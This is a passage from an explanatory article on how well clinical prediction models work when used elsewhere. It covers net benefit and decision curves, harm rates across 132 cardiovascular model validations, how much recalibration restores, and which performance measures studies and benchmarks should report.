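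The net benefit of giving everyone with an ovarian tumour advanced surgery falls from 0.458 at a 5% risk threshold to 0.142 at 40%, because unnecessary operations count for more as the threshold rises. Choosing patients for surgery with the ADNEX model gives a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one throughout this range, which covers the thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable.

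A model's net benefit line is the highest at a given threshold only if the patients it flags have an outcome rate above that threshold and the patients it doesn't flag have a rate below it. Treating no one would be better if the flagged patients' rate were below the threshold, and treating everyone would be better if the unflagged patients' rate were above it.

In a constructed example, a heart model has an AUROC of 0.62, close to the median in the trials. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a heart attack. The model's original predictions are too high on average and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.5.

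| Group | Patients | Actual risk | Original prediction | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 6% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 6% |
| Middle | 400 | 10% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 10% |
| High | 200 | 18% | 52.4% | 26.8% | 18% |

Three points on each decision curve are enough to show the pattern:

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Original model | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected |
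|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0 | −0.055 | −0.005 | 0 |

At the 20% threshold, the original model flags the middle and high groups, whose actual risk averages only 12.7%. Correcting the intercept divides everyone's odds by three, which makes the average prediction right but leaves the predictions too extreme. The corrected model still flags the high group at the 20% threshold. At 5%, the correction causes harm that the original model did not, because it leaves the low group untreated although their risk is 6%.

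Correcting the slope as well removes the harm, but doctors would then treat everyone at the 5% threshold and no one at the 20% threshold, which they could do without a model. The AUROC is 0.62 in all three versions.

### How often using a model did harm

Gulati and colleagues call a model harmful at a threshold if its net benefit is below that of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better. They checked for harm at thresholds equal to half the prevalence, the prevalence and twice the prevalence, and then over the whole range from half to twice. The table gives the number of harmful models among the 132 validations, before and after three kinds of correction.

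| Version of the model | At half the prevalence | At the prevalence | At twice the prevalence | Anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 10 | 58 | 120 |
| Intercept corrected | 64 | 0 | 53 | 97 |
| Intercept and slope corrected | 25 | 0 | 26 | 70 |
| Refitted | 23 | 0 | 29 | 63 |

Without correction, 91% of the models were harmful somewhere in the range, but only 8% were harmful at a threshold equal to the prevalence. The formula for net benefit explains the difference. At that threshold, treating everyone and treating no one both score zero, and the model scores

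net benefit = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When the decision threshold equals the average risk, a model is useful if it flags a larger share of the people who have the outcome than of those who don't, which even a weak model usually does. At a much lower threshold, treating everyone is already a good policy, so a model helps only if it can identify people whose risk is very low. Gulati and colleagues conclude that models of typical quality should generally be reserved for decisions with a threshold near the average risk.

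Doctors can't always choose such a threshold. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the project's final report to its funder, gives the example of US guidelines that recommend statins to people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%. After studies found that the recommended equations overestimated risk in several populations, some doctors argued for instead giving statins to the kinds of patients who had benefited in trials.

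The 91% figure probably overstates the danger. A model counts as harmful if its net benefit falls even slightly below that of the better alternative at a single threshold. The thresholds also depend on the prevalence, not on the benefits and harms of any particular treatment. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that many of these models may be beneficial at most thresholds, including the ones that matter in practice. But 55% of the models were harmful at a threshold of half the prevalence, so the problem doesn't depend on searching the whole range.

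### Did ranking, calibration and decisions fail together?

The final report gives separate results for four kinds of model. The loss of AUROC is again the share of its original margin above 0.5 that disappeared.

| Kind of model | Loss of AUROC | Calibration slope | Average error ÷ prevalence | Harmful at half / at / at twice the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 24% | 0.84 | 0.4 | 32% / 0% / 25% |
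| Acute heart failure | 40% | 0.87 | 0.5 | 29% / 29% / 57% |
| Chronic heart failure | 55% | 0.46 | 0.5 | 64% / 4% / 43% |
| Healthy people at risk | 60% | 0.62 | 0.6 | 66% / 8% / 50% |

The models that lost the most AUROC were also the most often harmful at a threshold of half the prevalence. Performance and harm were only loosely related, though, since the models for acute heart failure had the best calibration slope but were the most often harmful at the other two thresholds.

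Results for individual validations are more informative. The next table shows how many showed no harm at any of the three thresholds. The counts are calculated from percentages in the final report. The report lists the average error of the eight best validations as above 0.3, but "above" must be a misprint for "below", because the other percentages would otherwise be impossible.

| | Average error below 0.3 | Average error 0.3 or more |
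|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.7 or more | 7 of 8 harmless | 6 of 18 harmless |
| AUROC below 0.7 | 4 of 13 harmless | 5 of 93 harmless |

Most validations failed on all three measures. Even among the 26 validations with an AUROC of at least 0.7, half were harmful at one or more of the three thresholds, and most of those were poorly calibrated. The groups are small and the cut-offs come from an exploratory analysis, so the shares could easily differ in another sample.

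### What recalibration restored

Gulati and colleagues corrected each model in three increasingly thorough ways. They used all the patients in each trial and did not test how few would be enough, so the estimates below of how much data is needed come from other sources.

- **Correcting the intercept** adds one number to every patient's log-odds, so that the average predicted risk matches the local outcome rate. In the constructed example, the model's odds were three times too high. With 1,000 local patients, 100 of whom had the outcome, a hospital would usually estimate this factor at between 2.4 and 3.7.
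- **Correcting the slope as well** also multiplies the log-odds by a number, which requires each patient's outcome alongside their prediction. With the same 1,000 patients, the estimate of the slope would usually be between 0.3 and 0.7, when the right value is 0.5.
- **Refitting** estimates a new weight for every feature. The final report treats overfitting as negligible with at least 25 outcomes per candidate feature. A model with ten features would then need 250 outcomes, or 2,500 patients if 10% have the outcome.

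Correcting the intercept reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%. Correcting the slope as well reduced it by 93%, and refitting the model reduced it by 94%. These are best cases, because the researchers corrected and tested each model on the same patients, but even with this advantage refitting added little. *External validation and update of the J-ACCESS model in an Italian cohort* similarly found that an updated heart-risk model performed about the same as one with a corrected slope.

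The right correction depends on the type of error. For acute coronary syndrome, correcting the intercept alone prevented harm in all but one or two models at each threshold. For chronic heart failure, where the predictions were far too extreme, the same correction reduced the average error by only 23%, and most of the improvement came from correcting the slope.

Correcting the intercept and slope can't improve ranking. Both corrections apply the same formula to every patient, so the order of predicted risks stays the same as long as the slope is positive. Refitting can change the order and did improve AUROC, but it can't supply information that the features lack. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, also lists adding new features as an option. Liu and colleagues did this when they added language skills to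 their income model.

After refitting, nearly half of the models were still harmful at some threshold in the range. A perfectly calibrated model can't do worse than treating everyone or no one, so either these models' predicted risks were still somewhat miscalibrated or their net benefit dipped slightly by chance.

### Why one validation is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that no model is ever validated once and for all, for three reasons.

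Patients differ between places. Researchers tested a model that predicts death from Covid-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, but in a new group the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

Measurements differ too. In a study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. The clinicians who recorded high rates had asked more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

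Patients and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so someone who monitored only how well it ranked patients would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

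Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it, then monitoring and updating it. They cite rules of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Good results in dozens of hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results in the next one.

### Which measures to report

Published studies rarely provide the information needed to judge this. The final report covers 1,846 earlier validations of cardiovascular models, of which 91% reported an AUROC but only 53% reported any measure of calibration. Other areas of heart research have the same gap. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review of models that predict heart damage from cancer immunotherapy, found only seven models with an external validation and several with no check of calibration.

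Studies that do report calibration can still describe it incorrectly. *A pragmatic nomogram using routinely collected clinical variables to screen prevalent HFpEF* presents a model for a common type of heart failure. Its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 in a validation group of 2,026, and the paper reports good agreement between predicted and observed risks. But the calibration intercept was −1.54 with a slope of 1.06, which would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 18%. The paper also reports that using the model is better than testing everyone or testing no one at thresholds up to 73%. This is hard to reconcile with the intercept and slope, which imply that a patient would need a predicted risk of about 92% to have an actual risk of 73%.

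The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. One of their criteria is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong risks can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. Accuracy doesn't meet this criterion at any threshold other than 50%. They advise against 15 of the 32 measures they examined and add that no particular AUROC makes a model useful.

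A public benchmark could reasonably score ranking alone. Net benefit depends on the decision threshold, which differs between clinicians, so no single figure applies to all of them. Calibration in the benchmark's test population is also weak evidence of calibration in a user's own population. A user with local outcome data can easily correct the intercept and slope, but improving the ranking may take a new model. Wan and colleagues note that calibration matters mainly when people rely on the values of the risks, not just their order.

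Expected cost, another measure of clinical utility in the 2024 guidance, supports part of this argument. It scores each model at the threshold that minimizes the total harm from its errors, so miscalibration that leaves the order of patients unchanged doesn't affect the score. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best threshold for ADNEX in the validation data is 6% instead of 10%, probably because ADNEX underestimates risk. In this sense, ranking measures how well a model could perform after recalibration.

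This makes AUROC a sensible way to compare training methods, but a weak basis for deciding whether to use a model. Gulati and colleagues point out that recalibration may be impossible in many clinical settings, and a hospital that doesn't collect outcomes can't do it at all. Even after the intercept and slope were corrected on the test patients themselves, 45 of the 132 validations showed harm at one or more of the three main thresholds. Users' thresholds also differ, which is a reason to publish the whole decision curve so that each user can read the net benefit at their own threshold. A benchmark could test the claim that recalibration needs little data by recalibrating every model on the same small sample of labelled OOD cases, then plotting its decision curve on the remaining cases.
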